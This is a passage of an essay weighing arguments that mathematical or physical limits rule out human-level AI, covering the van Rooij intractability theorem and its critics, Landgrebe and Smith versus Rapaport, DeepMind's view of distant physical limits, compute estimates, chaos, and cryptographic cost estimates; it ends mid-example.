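Dettmers's limits concern chips, energy and money, and better methods could let AI developers use less of each. Two groups of researchers argue that no such improvement would be enough, because the obstacle is mathematical. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) present a theorem about learning from examples. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that nobody can model a human brain well enough to engineer anything that matches it.

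### Learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from records of what people do. Each record pairs a situation s with a behaviour b, both written as bit strings. Ingenia can draw as many records as she likes from a distribution D, which determines how often each pair turns up. She has to find a program of length at most K that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance.

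Let B be the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s the set of behaviours that people may show in situation s. A random choice is then human-like with probability |B_s|/|B|. Ingenia's program A has to satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of n, as 1/n or 1/n^3 does. Ingenia may even fail on most attempts, as long as her chance of success doesn't shrink faster than that either. The paper's name for this task is AI-by-Learning.

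Other assumptions also favour Ingenia. Her records contain no errors or bias, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists and she only has to find it.

Their theorem is that AI-by-Learning is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A method that takes n^3 steps needs a million steps for a 100-bit input and eight million for a 200-bit input, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30 and 10^60. The theorem places AI-by-Learning among the NP-hard problems, which are intractable if P ≠ NP. The result therefore depends on a version of that unproved conjecture. The claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis does not settle the conjecture.

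### How the proof works

The proof is a reduction, showing that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that computer scientists already consider intractable. A solver for Perfect-vs-Chance receives examples, each a string of n bits with a label of 0 or 1, and must decide which of two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. In the second case, the best program's advantage over 50% is at most 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1. With δ = 1/2 and strings of 10,000 bits, that is 1/2^100, or about 8 × 10^-31. A 2022 proof by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that telling the two cases apart is intractable, even with such a large gap between them.

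The reduction runs:

1. Suppose that a learning method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps limited by a fixed power of n.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem and give its examples to M as if they were records of human behaviour, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. There are two possible behaviours, so chance is 50%.
3. Run M many times, test each resulting program on fresh examples, and keep the most accurate one.
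4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".
5. This answer is almost always right. If a perfect program exists, M will very probably find one that beats chance in at least one of the runs. If none exists, no program M finds can pass the test.
6. M would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance in polynomial time, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

The testing doesn't take too long, because the number of examples needed grows only with the square of the precision required. The solver needs a few million examples to tell an advantage of one in a thousand from luck.

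Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even a coherent part of one, though they accept that a computer could have a human-like mind in principle. They call such systems decoys and predict that, however much AI improves, it will remain "wrong in exponentially many situations". They argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because anyone who could model each capacity and join the pieces quickly would have a tractable method for the whole.

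They also argue that nobody can call AGI inevitable without a tractable method that provably finds it. That is a fair demand of someone who claims certainty. A forecaster who only thinks AGI is likely doesn't need such a proof, since engineers often succeed with methods that aren't guaranteed to work.

### Arbitrary data and human data

Van Rooij and colleagues define D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their reduction requires a learner that succeeds for any D. Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that this mismatch makes the proof fail. If D can be any distribution that a fast program can generate, the theorem shows only that some simple programs cannot be learned from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. If D is human behaviour, the reduction fails, because a learner that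 can learn human behaviour might be useless on the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance.

A cipher shows how hard learning can be in the worst case. Suppose each situation is a block of 128 bits, and the behaviour is the first bit of its AES encryption under a secret 256-bit key. AES with the key written into it is a short, fast program that predicts every behaviour perfectly. To a learner without the key, the behaviours look random, and predicting them even slightly better than chance would mean finding a flaw in AES. Guerzhoy gives the similar example of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that nobody knows how to undo. Nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour contains such patterns.

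Nothing in the proof refers to people, so Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labelled photographs of ImageNet. The same steps would then prove that no program can learn to name the objects in the photographs, which programs have been doing since 2012. He adds an even simpler task that the proof would also show to be intractable, sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

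Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one logical formula hard because formulas in general are hard. Deciding whether any setting of the variables makes a formula true is NP-hard when its clauses contain three variables each, but a fast method exists when they contain two. Human behaviour might also have structure that makes the problem easier. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. Guerzhoy notes that van Rooij and colleagues emphasise one restriction on D, that a fast program must be able to generate the data. This restriction still allows endless gibberish that no person would produce.

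He also rejects their claim to have found a lower bound on the difficulty of building human-like AI. They reasoned that Ingenia's task is easier than a real engineer's because she has perfect data and an undemanding target. But her task is harder in one respect, since she has to succeed on every distribution and a real engineer has to succeed on only one, so a lower bound on her task isn't a lower bound on the engineer's.

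Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour contains some unlearnable parts, because people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, including a cipher. Guerzhoy answers that if the records include the written steps, the algorithm may become easy to learn. If they leave out both the steps and the secret key, the task is impossible but uninteresting. No person could predict the encrypted text either, so failing to do so doesn't make a machine less intelligent than a person.

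A successful proof would also have to account for inductive bias, a learner's tendency to favour some patterns over others before it has seen any data. No learner does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem, but a learner whose bias suits the problem can do very well. The networks that first mastered ImageNet check every part of a picture for the same small patterns, which suits photographs because an object looks much the same wherever it appears. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find a bias that leads to AGI and that nobody has proved AGI inevitable, but he denies that anyone has proved it out of reach.

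His objection succeeds. The theorem concerns the worst case, and human behaviour may be a much easier one.

### Slightly better than chance

Van Rooij and colleagues require only that their program beat random behaviour by a small margin, and they claim that existing AI systems fail to do even that.

For real human behaviour, however, the target is so low that a trivial program reaches it. There are about 4 × 10^28 strings of 20 letters and spaces, and a person would say hardly any of them, so a random reply is almost never human-like. A program that answers "Sorry?" to every remark does far better, because people sometimes answer almost any remark that way. It meets the formal definition of success in conversation without having learned anything. The task in the theorem is hard only because D might be something like the output of a cipher, where no such simple reply works.

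A defender could require a sensible reply nearly every time. That would exclude the "Sorry?" program, and the stricter task would still be intractable for arbitrary data. But Guerzhoy's objection would apply equally to it.

Matching human behaviour is also a different goal from matching human ability. A program that imitated people faithfully would make arithmetic mistakes, which are undesirable in a useful machine. An AI could be as capable as a person at most tasks while doing them in ways no person would.

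That difference matters more to psychologists, who are the paper's main audience. Van Rooij and colleagues warn them not to treat AI systems as models of the mind, and that warning doesn't depend on the theorem. Two programs can sort the same list by different steps, so a machine that gives the same answers as a person may work nothing like a brain.

### Children and evolution

Children learn to talk and behave largely from the examples around them, and they do it in a few years. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that thought is computation, which would make a child's brain a learning method with limited time. If their theorem ruled out learning human behaviour from examples, it would also rule out children learning it that way.

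They could reply that a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and that Ingenia has no such advantage. In Guerzhoy's terms, evolution supplied the inductive bias. The theorem would then have to show that engineers can't find a suitable bias, which it doesn't address.

Evolution raises the same problem, since it produced human brains through a process with no intelligence. Van Rooij and colleagues don't answer this directly, but they cite a 2020 paper in which Patricia Rich, van Rooij and two others argued that theorists who credit evolution with making thought tractable only move the difficulty from the brain to evolution. Even if that is right, evolution did produce brains, so worst-case hardness didn't stop it. But it took billions of years and never had to reproduce a target set in advance, so its success doesn't show that engineers will be quick. How much of that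 time engineers can save is a question of practical feasibility.

### Brains as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith, an AI entrepreneur and a philosopher, first made their case in the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025). They argue that AGI is mathematically impossible because computers can only run algorithms, and an algorithm carries out a mathematical model. If nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system, they argue, no amount of computing will reproduce what that system does.

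They contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems, whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. A complex system exchanges energy with its surroundings and never settles into equilibrium. Its parts affect one another, its behaviour depends on context, and the range of states it can enter keeps changing. They count every living organism as complex, along with most of the world it lives in.

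Such systems are also non-ergodic, meaning that the average over one long history can differ from the average over many separate histories at one moment. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two is 1.05, so a large group's average wealth should grow by 5% a round. But a player who wins one round and loses one ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, players who each started with $100 have an expected average of about $13,000, because a few win enormous sums, while the typical player has 52 cents.

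Machine learning also depends on the future resembling the past. Developers measure a model's error rate on the examples they have and expect a similar rate on new ones, which is reasonable if both sets come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings keep producing situations that no earlier sample could represent, so a low error rate in testing doesn't guarantee good performance later.

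The gamble undermines part of this argument, because it is non-ergodic but can be modeled exactly with two numbers and a fair coin. Landgrebe and Smith say that the example is too simple to show whether anyone can model real complex systems. If so, the obstacle must be something other than non-ergodicity. Also, the lack of a guarantee that a model will work in new situations does not prove that it will fail in them.

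### Rapaport's objections

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, reviewed the book's first edition in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He reconstructs the book's argument from four premises and disputes how it uses each one.

| Premise | Rapaport's objection |
|---|---|
| 1. AI is the use of mathematics to model the functions of the human brain | AI investigates how much of thinking is computable, whether or not a brain does it |
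| 2. The human brain is a complex system | Even if it is, thinking may not require such a system |
| 3. Only a software emulation of the human "neurocognitive system" could be as intelligent as a person | A machine only has to perform within the human range, by any method |
| 4. Mathematics cannot model a complex system well enough to predict its behaviour | The book shows only that no known method can |

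If all four premises are true, nobody can engineer a machine with human-level intelligence.

Rapaport addresses the need for emulation by distinguishing copying what a system does from copying how it does it. Two programs can give the same output for every input without sharing any intermediate steps. There is also no standard human brain to copy, since people differ and all of them count as intelligent. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly."

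Most of the argument depends on the claim about mathematics. Rapaport distinguishes a logical "cannot", which would need a proof covering every possible method, from an epistemic one, which means nobody now knows how. The book claims the logical kind and compares its result to the proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. But it contains no such proof. Its evidence is a survey of existing methods, and it says complex systems don't fit "any known type" of model. To rule out new types, it says the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought the necessary revolution in mathematics was impossible. Comte was in a similar position when he knew of no way to learn what the stars are made of.

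Rapaport also doubts that the survey is complete. The first edition lists three kinds of logic that a computer can handle, and he names three more, including one that researchers at his and Smith's university had studied for about 40 years. The book cites a textbook on complex systems for support, but that textbook says such systems are algorithmic.

In the book, Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual-motion machine. Conservation of energy rules that machine out whatever its design, but they have no comparable law against AGI. Their 2026 essay replies to the physicist David Deutsch, who proposed in 1985 that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. Landgrebe and Smith call this an unproved conjecture, and add that a simulation would need the equations and starting state of about 10^26 interacting particles, as well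 as the brain's surroundings. They say their claim is that nobody can obtain this information, not that a complex system's behaviour would be uncomputable if someone had it.

A shortage of knowledge is a form of practical infeasibility, not mathematical impossibility. People may well never know enough to copy a particular brain exactly, because measuring every particle in a living person looks hopeless. But that would rule out AGI only if AGI required such a copy.

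### How exact a model has to be

Rapaport quotes passages from the first edition that call inexact predictions "insufficient" for a machine meant to replace people at complex tasks, and that say self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof. He replies that human drivers aren't perfect either. The relevant test is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total, even if some are of a new kind. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its cars had far fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would be expected to have on the same roads. The company was judging its own product, but building that product did not require an exact model of a city.

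One reason the book gives for demanding so much is that an approximate model of a complex system drifts away from reality exponentially fast. Rapaport takes this as a claim about NP-hard problems, but it reads more naturally as a description of chaos, in which small errors grow quickly. Chaos prevents long forecasts, but a machine that keeps observing the system can correct its errors. If an error of one millimetre doubles every second, it exceeds a metre after ten seconds. If the machine measures its position ten times a second to within one millimetre, the error stays below 1.1 millimetres.

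Rapaport goes further, arguing that any agent needs an incomplete model because an agent that took account of everything would be too overwhelmed to act. Engineers also build things they can't fully analyse. The book itself counts steam engines as complex systems, and people built them long before they had a good theory of heat.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) accept that partial models work for some purposes, citing language models' mostly correct grammar. But they insist that intelligence needs the entire system, because diseases and drugs that disturb only part of the brain can severely damage thought. This shows that brains depend on many of their parts, but not that every intelligent machine must have equivalents of them. Even brains can lose a great deal and still work. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy, and many of these children still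 learn to talk and go to school.

### How people cope with new situations

If no learner could cope with a world that keeps changing, people couldn't either. Landgrebe and Smith answer that brains respond appropriately to such situations without any preparation, which is what they mean by intelligence. That describes the ability without explaining why a machine can't have it. Rapaport asks Landgrebe and Smith whether they credit people with some mysterious vital power. They deny this and describe themselves as strict materialists.

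Their best answer would be that evolution built brains without modelling anything, while engineers have to work from models. But natural selection also fits organisms to the past. It shaped human brains in environments without algebra or traffic, yet those brains can handle both. If adaptation to old conditions can produce the ability to handle new ones, the fact that conditions change doesn't show that machine learning will fail.

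The dispute then depends on how well machines handle unfamiliar material, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that the usual tests exaggerate this ability. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, after finding serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it had audited. Some models could also reproduce reference solutions they had probably seen in training. Leading models scored over 70% on this test but only about 23% on a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, when it came out in 2025, although the new problems were also harder. By February 2026 OpenAI was reporting about 57% on the public part of SWE-bench Pro. Landgrebe and Smith concede that a faulty test doesn't show that models lack the ability.

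Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on text sequences absent from their training data. Recent mathematics counts against this. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-produced proof, written in Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. No proof existed before, so the training data could not have contained one. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics is a logic system because it has strict rules, and that they always expected computers to handle such systems. Conversation, which they consider beyond any machine, would test their theory more directly.

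## The case that physical limits are too distant to matter for AI

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind accept that physics limits what computers can do, but they think the limits are much too far away to affect forecasts about AI. Their paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sets out a plan for preventing AI from doing severe harm. The plan depends on how soon AGI might arrive, and they consider arrival by 2030 plausible. They define AGI as a system that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, so their forecast leaves out the physical work that Dettmers includes.

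Moore's law is the observation that computing power doubles every 18 months to two years. Shah and colleagues, citing Lloyd and another pair of physicists, say that ultimate physical limits must end this growth by 2250 on one estimate and within 600 years on a looser one. They expect these limits to have no meaningful effect on when AGI arrives, because today's hardware is so far from them. In a 2017 reply to Walsh, Yampolskiy similarly wrote that limits to intelligence definitely exist but may be too remote to reach in practice.

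### Two dates for the end of Moore's law

The year 2250 comes from the one-kilogram computer that Lloyd described in 2000, which could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. He put the computers of his day at about 10^10, so matching it would take an improvement of roughly 10^40, or 133 doublings. He assumed one doubling every two years, which makes 266 years, and he gave this as 250. Shah and colleagues attach the date to 18-month doublings, which would take 200 years and end around 2200, but this error doesn't affect a forecast for 2030.

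Today's AI hardware is still far below the physical limits on computation. A server with eight H100 chips weighs 130 kilograms, according to the physicist Dan Roberts in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*. It performs about 6 × 10^13 operations a second per kilogram. Even if each of these counts as a thousand of Lloyd's simpler operations, the server falls short of his limit by a factor of about 10^34.

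The figure of 600 years comes from Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, who asked how much computing any civilisation could ever do. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so beyond a certain distance, called the horizon, galaxies recede so fast that no signal they send from now on will ever reach us. A civilisation can therefore gather only a finite amount of energy, however long it lasts. The calculation runs:

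1. Machines travel outwards at almost the speed of light, turn the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. Radiation from more than halfway to the horizon never arrives, which leaves one eighth of the volume.
2. The expansion weakens the radiation on its way, so only about an eighth of the energy sent gets home. The civilisation collects 1/64 of the energy within the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules.
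3. An accelerating universe never cools below a few times 10^-30 kelvins. At that temperature, processing a bit costs at least kT ln 2, or 2.6 × 10^-53 joules.
4. Dividing the energy by the cost per bit gives a total of 1.35 × 10^120 bits.

Krauss and Starkman do not show the last step of their calculation, but 1.35 × 10^120 is about 2^399, and 399 doublings at 18 months each take just under 600 years. That count starts from a single operation. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* estimates that human-made computers had already performed about 10^30 operations, which would leave about 450 years. The limit also assumes that processing each bit uses energy, which an ideal reversible computer would avoid.

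If the largest AI training runs kept growing fourfold a year, one run would reach Krauss and Starkman's total in about 155 years. So Shah and colleagues' conclusion about the next decade or two holds even at this much faster rate.

Neither date is a forecast that hardware will keep improving until then. Lloyd thought that highly unlikely, and called Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature". Much nearer obstacles could stop the improvement. Ho and colleagues' central estimate was that present chip technology could achieve only a 200-fold gain in efficiency, and Roberts cites estimates that silicon transistors can shrink only by another factor of four before heat starts to cause errors. Shah and colleagues discuss electricity, chip supply and data separately, relying on the Epoch AI study of what developers could build by 2030. Their paragraph on Lloyd is a good answer to someone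 who cites the ultimate limits of physics against AGI, but not to Dettmers.

### The brain as a working example

A distant physical limit is irrelevant only if the goal is well short of it. The usual evidence that human-level intelligence is well short of physical limits is the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts and fits inside a skull. Because the brain exists, no law of nature forbids a physical system with human-level intelligence, or requires it to be large or use a lot of power.

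It is harder to say how much computing that takes. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation. The most direct method counts signals between brain cells. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one cell passes a signal to another, and each passes 0.1 to 1 signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 arithmetic operations (FLOP) to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second.

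Another of his methods uses the Landauer limit. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts can erase at most 6.7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every operation in the brain erases at least one bit, the brain can perform at most that many operations a second. Dettmers's 2015 estimate of at least 10^21 a second is below this maximum, but it is 10,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

In a summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. A single H100 does about that much arithmetic, but it has far too little memory to store 10^14 synapses. At one byte per synapse, that would take 100 terabytes, the combined memory of 1,250 H100s. A company could buy that many for under $40 million, so if Carlsmith is roughly right, developers mainly lack the knowledge of what to run on them.

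That missing knowledge is the weak point of the brain argument. Engineers can't necessarily build an equivalent of something just because it exists. The Sun has released energy by fusion for 4.6 billion years, but nobody has yet built a commercial fusion power station. The Sun's gravity holds its hot gas together, but this takes the mass of a star, so engineers have to find another way. A brain also has advantages that are hard to copy, because it grows from a single cell, repairs itself, and has wiring produced by a very long evolutionary history. Nobody can tell from a natural example alone when an artificial one will arrive, since birds had been flying for about 150 million years before the Wright brothers flew.

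Someone can also accept the brain argument but deny that a digital computer could do the same job. Genewein and colleagues mention the physicist Roger Penrose, who proposed that understanding consciousness may require new physics that no computer can simulate. He could agree that a physical system can be intelligent and still hold that it has to use that physics. Few scientists accept his proposal, but the fact that the brain runs on 20 watts does not refute it.

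The human brain is not evidence of a ceiling on AI either. Shah and colleagues looked for a principled reason why AI should stop improving at the level of the most capable people and found none. They note that chess programs have already passed that level. By their figures, the best program in 2024 was rated 3,643, against a human record of 2,882, so it should take about 98.8% of the points against the highest-rated player in history.

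### The computing it would take to repeat evolution

Evolution produced the brain without anyone understanding how intelligence works, so one way to build an intelligent machine would be to simulate evolution. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation this would take as part of a forecast of AI progress. She assumed that about 10^21 animals with nervous systems were alive at any time, most of them as simple as a tiny worm, and that each performed around 10^4 FLOP per second, which gives a total of about 10^41 FLOP over roughly a billion years.

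Published estimates for the largest AI training runs are around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is smaller than the computation needed to repeat evolution by a factor of 200 trillion. According to Roberts, an eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so at full speed it performs 8 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. Repeating evolution on such servers would take 1.25 × 10^29 joules. The table compares this with some smaller computations.

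| Computation | FLOP | Time the world now takes to use as much energy |
|---|---|---|
| One brain for 30 years, at 10^15 FLOP per second | 10^24 | 0.06 seconds |
| Largest published training estimates | 5 × 10^26 | 30 seconds |
| Cotra's overall median for training a human-level AI | 10^35 | 200 years |
| Repeating evolution | 10^41 | 200 million years |

No law of physics forbids the largest of these computations. Present chips would need 1.25 × 10^29 joules to run it, which the Sun gives off in under six minutes, and they would waste most of that energy. A computer that worked at the Landauer limit and erased a thousand bits for each FLOP would need only about as much energy as the world uses in 460 years. Lloyd's less extreme computer, made of a kilogram of ordinary matter, could finish the computation in a few hours.

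On present hardware, though, repeating evolution is practically infeasible. Finishing in a year would take about 3 × 10^18 H100s, which at $30,000 each would cost nearly a billion times what the world produces in a year. Exponential growth makes the gap look smaller than it is. Training runs that grew fourfold a year would reach 10^41 FLOP in about 24 years, but they could not keep growing that long on anything like present chips. Even after the 200-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues thought possible, a run of that size would use as much energy as humanity does in a million years.

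Cotra's figure is only an upper bound on the computation needed to produce human-level intelligence. Evolution was a very wasteful method, since natural selection did not select directly for intelligence and worms account for most of the total. An engineer who did select directly for it, or who started from a design that already worked, might need far less. Cotra's overall median, which also took other comparisons into account, is 10^35 FLOP, a million times lower, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. A much lower comparison is a single brain, which performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years on Carlsmith's central estimate. The largest training runs have already used 500 times as much, though a child starts with a brain that evolution has shaped.

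The estimate of 10^41 may be too low even as an upper bound. It includes the computation in animals' nervous systems but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. Intelligence may also have evolved on Earth by luck. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, intelligent observers will still find that it evolved on theirs. In that case, a simulation of the same amount of evolution could easily fail to produce intelligence.

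Cotra's forecast changed by 12 years although the physics stayed the same. According to Shah and colleagues, her median date for AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution was 2052 in her 2020 report, and two years later she moved it to 2040.

### What physics rules out for a superintelligence

Roberts concluded that physical limits probably don't matter in practice to someone who thinks of AI as a new technology, even an extremely powerful one, but probably do matter to someone who imagines an infinitely powerful god. He calculated that about 10^37 GPUs packed together, with the mass of about 80 million Suns, would collapse into a black hole, and asked what an AI could do with 10^37 GPUs that it could not do with 10^36.

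Genewein and colleagues, also mostly at Google DeepMind, reach a similar view in their 2026 report. They use "artificial superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. They write that such a system would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and they list six kinds of limits it would face. The table gives examples of each.

| Kind of limit | Example |
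|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Nobody on Earth can put a question to Mars and get the answer in under six minutes |
| Real time | A ten-year drug trial takes ten years, unless a simulation can replace it |
| Manipulating matter | A power station takes time, energy and materials to build, whoever designs it |
| Ignorance | No instrument measures anything with unlimited precision |
| Computational complexity | No fast program can play perfect chess on boards of every size |
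| Logic | No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop |

Genewein and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell from this list of limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. They also note that the complexity limits often concern the worst case, and that approximate solutions can work well with much less computation.

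The second law of thermodynamics, for example, does not make ageing inevitable, although people sometimes say it does. Disorder has to increase only in an isolated system, and a body takes in food and gives off heat, so it can in principle go on repairing itself. Bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years, while the longest human life on record is 122, so no law of physics caps a mammal's life at the human maximum. But this does not show that anyone can find a treatment for ageing.

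The limit on real time more definitely restricts how soon an AI could confirm some results. Suppose a superintelligence designed a drug tomorrow that let people live to 150. A volunteer aged 50 would have to take it for a century before anyone could confirm the result directly. Doctors might accept earlier evidence, such as slower damage to cells, and the AI might be right about the drug long before it could prove that it worked.

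Roberts left open whether physics would stop an AI from simulating a billion people. At Carlsmith's central estimate, simulating a billion brains would take 10^24 FLOP per second, or a billion H100s. Their servers would draw about 1.25 terawatts, more than a third of the electricity the world now generates. That would be a huge undertaking, but it would not violate any physical law. Copying a particular person is much harder, because the AI would first have to measure that person's brain, and nobody knows how detailed the measurements would need to be.

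### Forecasting a chaotic system

Long-range weather forecasting is one of the few concrete abilities that physical limits do largely settle. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a small error in a forecaster's picture of today's weather grows exponentially. If the error doubles every d days, then after t days it has grown from e to

e × 2^(t/d).

Measure the error as a share of the difference between the weather on two randomly chosen days in the same season. Once it reaches 1, the forecast is no better than a guess. This happens after d × log2(1/e) days. With a doubling time of a day and a half, which is realistic for large weather systems, the formula gives:

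| Error at the start | Days until the forecast is useless |
|---|---|
| 1 part in 100 | 10 |
| 1 part in 1,000 | 15 |
| 1 part in a million | 30 |
| 1 part in a billion | 45 |
| 1 part in 10^73 | 365 |

Forecasting the weather five days further ahead requires measurements ten times as precise, much as each bit added to a cipher's key doubles the work of guessing it. A faster computer helps little, because the error is already in the data when the calculation starts. A forecast for a year ahead would need a precision of 1 part in 10^73. Wind speed has no meaningful value at that precision, because it is an average over molecules moving at random.

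The real atmosphere may be even harder to predict. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones. Suppose halving the size of the smallest feature the instruments can see adds three days to the forecast, and each further halving adds only 63% as much as the one before. The gains are then 3 days, 1.9 days, 1.2 days and so on, and their total never exceeds about eight days, however fine the measurements become.

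It is uncertain how far ahead daily weather can be forecast. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that cutting current errors in the starting conditions by 90% would extend useful forecasts by up to five days, to about 15 days. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim reported that an AI weather model kept some skill for more than 30 days when they used hindsight to choose its starting conditions. Real forecasters can't do that, but the result suggests that the familiar two-week limit may be too low. Neither study gives much reason to think that a superintelligence could predict whether it will rain in London on a given afternoon next year.

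Chaos limits prediction much more in some systems than in others. The orbits of the planets are chaotic too, but they are predictable for any purpose people have now, because an error in the Earth's position grows tenfold only about every ten million years. An error of 15 metres today becomes 150 million kilometres, the Earth's distance from the Sun, after 100 million years.

Some limits on prediction do not depend on chaos. In *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*, Wolpert proved that no computer can correctly predict every physical system, even if it is infinitely fast. His proof resembles the liar paradox. Suppose two computers could each predict everything, and the first has to predict whether a lamp will be on at noon. If the second controls the lamp, it can predict the first one's answer and do the opposite, so at least one of them must be wrong. Wolpert shows that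 the same conflict arises for any computer that is supposed to predict everything, as long as a second one like it could exist somewhere. The theorem still allows a computer that is right about nearly everything anyone cares about.

A superintelligence could also get around some of these limits by acting instead of predicting. For example, it could build a roof, which keeps out rain whether or not anyone forecast it. Chaos can even make a system easier to steer, because small pushes have large effects later. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers used small, well-timed burns and repeated passes by the Moon to send an old satellite with little fuel left toward a comet. It flew through the comet's tail in 1985.

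## Whether a limit binds the task or only one method

A limit may apply to a task or only to one way of doing it. For example, chaos prevents people from forecasting next year's rain, but they can still keep dry under a roof. Forecasts about AI often depend on the same distinction. Dettmers expects the limits of present chips and models to stop developers, while Shah and colleagues think the limits that apply to every machine are too far away to matter. To judge between them, a forecaster has to know whether a limit applies to the task itself or only to one method.

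A very large number can make a limit on one method look like a limit on the task. An estimate that a task will take quadrillions of years usually comes from counting the steps of one method and dividing by the speed of a computer. Several famous estimates of this kind were wrong, for different reasons.

### DES and the price of hardware

In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a 56-bit key, which allows about 7.2 × 10^16 keys. That year the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned that a $20 million machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, could try them all in less than a day. The National Bureau of Standards, which had issued the cipher, thought such a machine would be much harder and more expensive to build.

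Deep Crack, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation demonstrated in 1998, worked much as Diffie and Hellman had described. It tested about 90 billion keys a second and found a DES key in 56 hours, after trying a quarter of the possible keys. For the same speed, it cost about a seventh of their 1977 estimate, without adjusting for inflation. Chips had improved far more than sevenfold in those 21 years, so Diffie and Hellman's price was probably much too low for 1977, and the bureau's objection had merit.

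Cryptographers also found ways to attack DES in fewer steps. In 1994 Mitsuru Matsui recovered a key in 50 days with 12 workstations, but his method needed about 8.8 trillion blocks of text and their encrypted versions. Few real attackers could collect that much, so brute force remained the practical threat. It took as many tries in 1998 as in 1977, but each try had become cheaper.

### RSA-129 and a better method

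The RSA cipher, invented by Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, lets anyone encrypt a message with a published number, the product of two large primes. Only someone who knows the primes can decrypt it. In August 1977 Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* offered $100 for reading a message encrypted with a 129-digit number, now known as RSA-129. Gardner reported Rivest's estimate that factoring a number of about this size would take 40 quadrillion years. Rivest assumed the best methods then known and a computer that did each multiplication in a billionth of a second.

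The estimate was out of date within months. In their 1978 paper on RSA, the inventors used a faster method due to Richard Schroeppel and put its number of steps for factoring N at about

e^√(ln N × ln ln N).

For a 129-digit number, this comes to roughly 6 × 10^17 steps, which would take about 19,000 years at the paper's assumed speed of a million steps a second. The better method cut the time by a factor of two trillion, even though the assumed computer was a thousand times slower.

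In April 1994 Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland announced the factors, after about 600 volunteers had lent them computer time for eight months. They used the quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance had devised in 1981. It looks for two square numbers whose difference is a multiple of N. The steps for N = 1,649 are:

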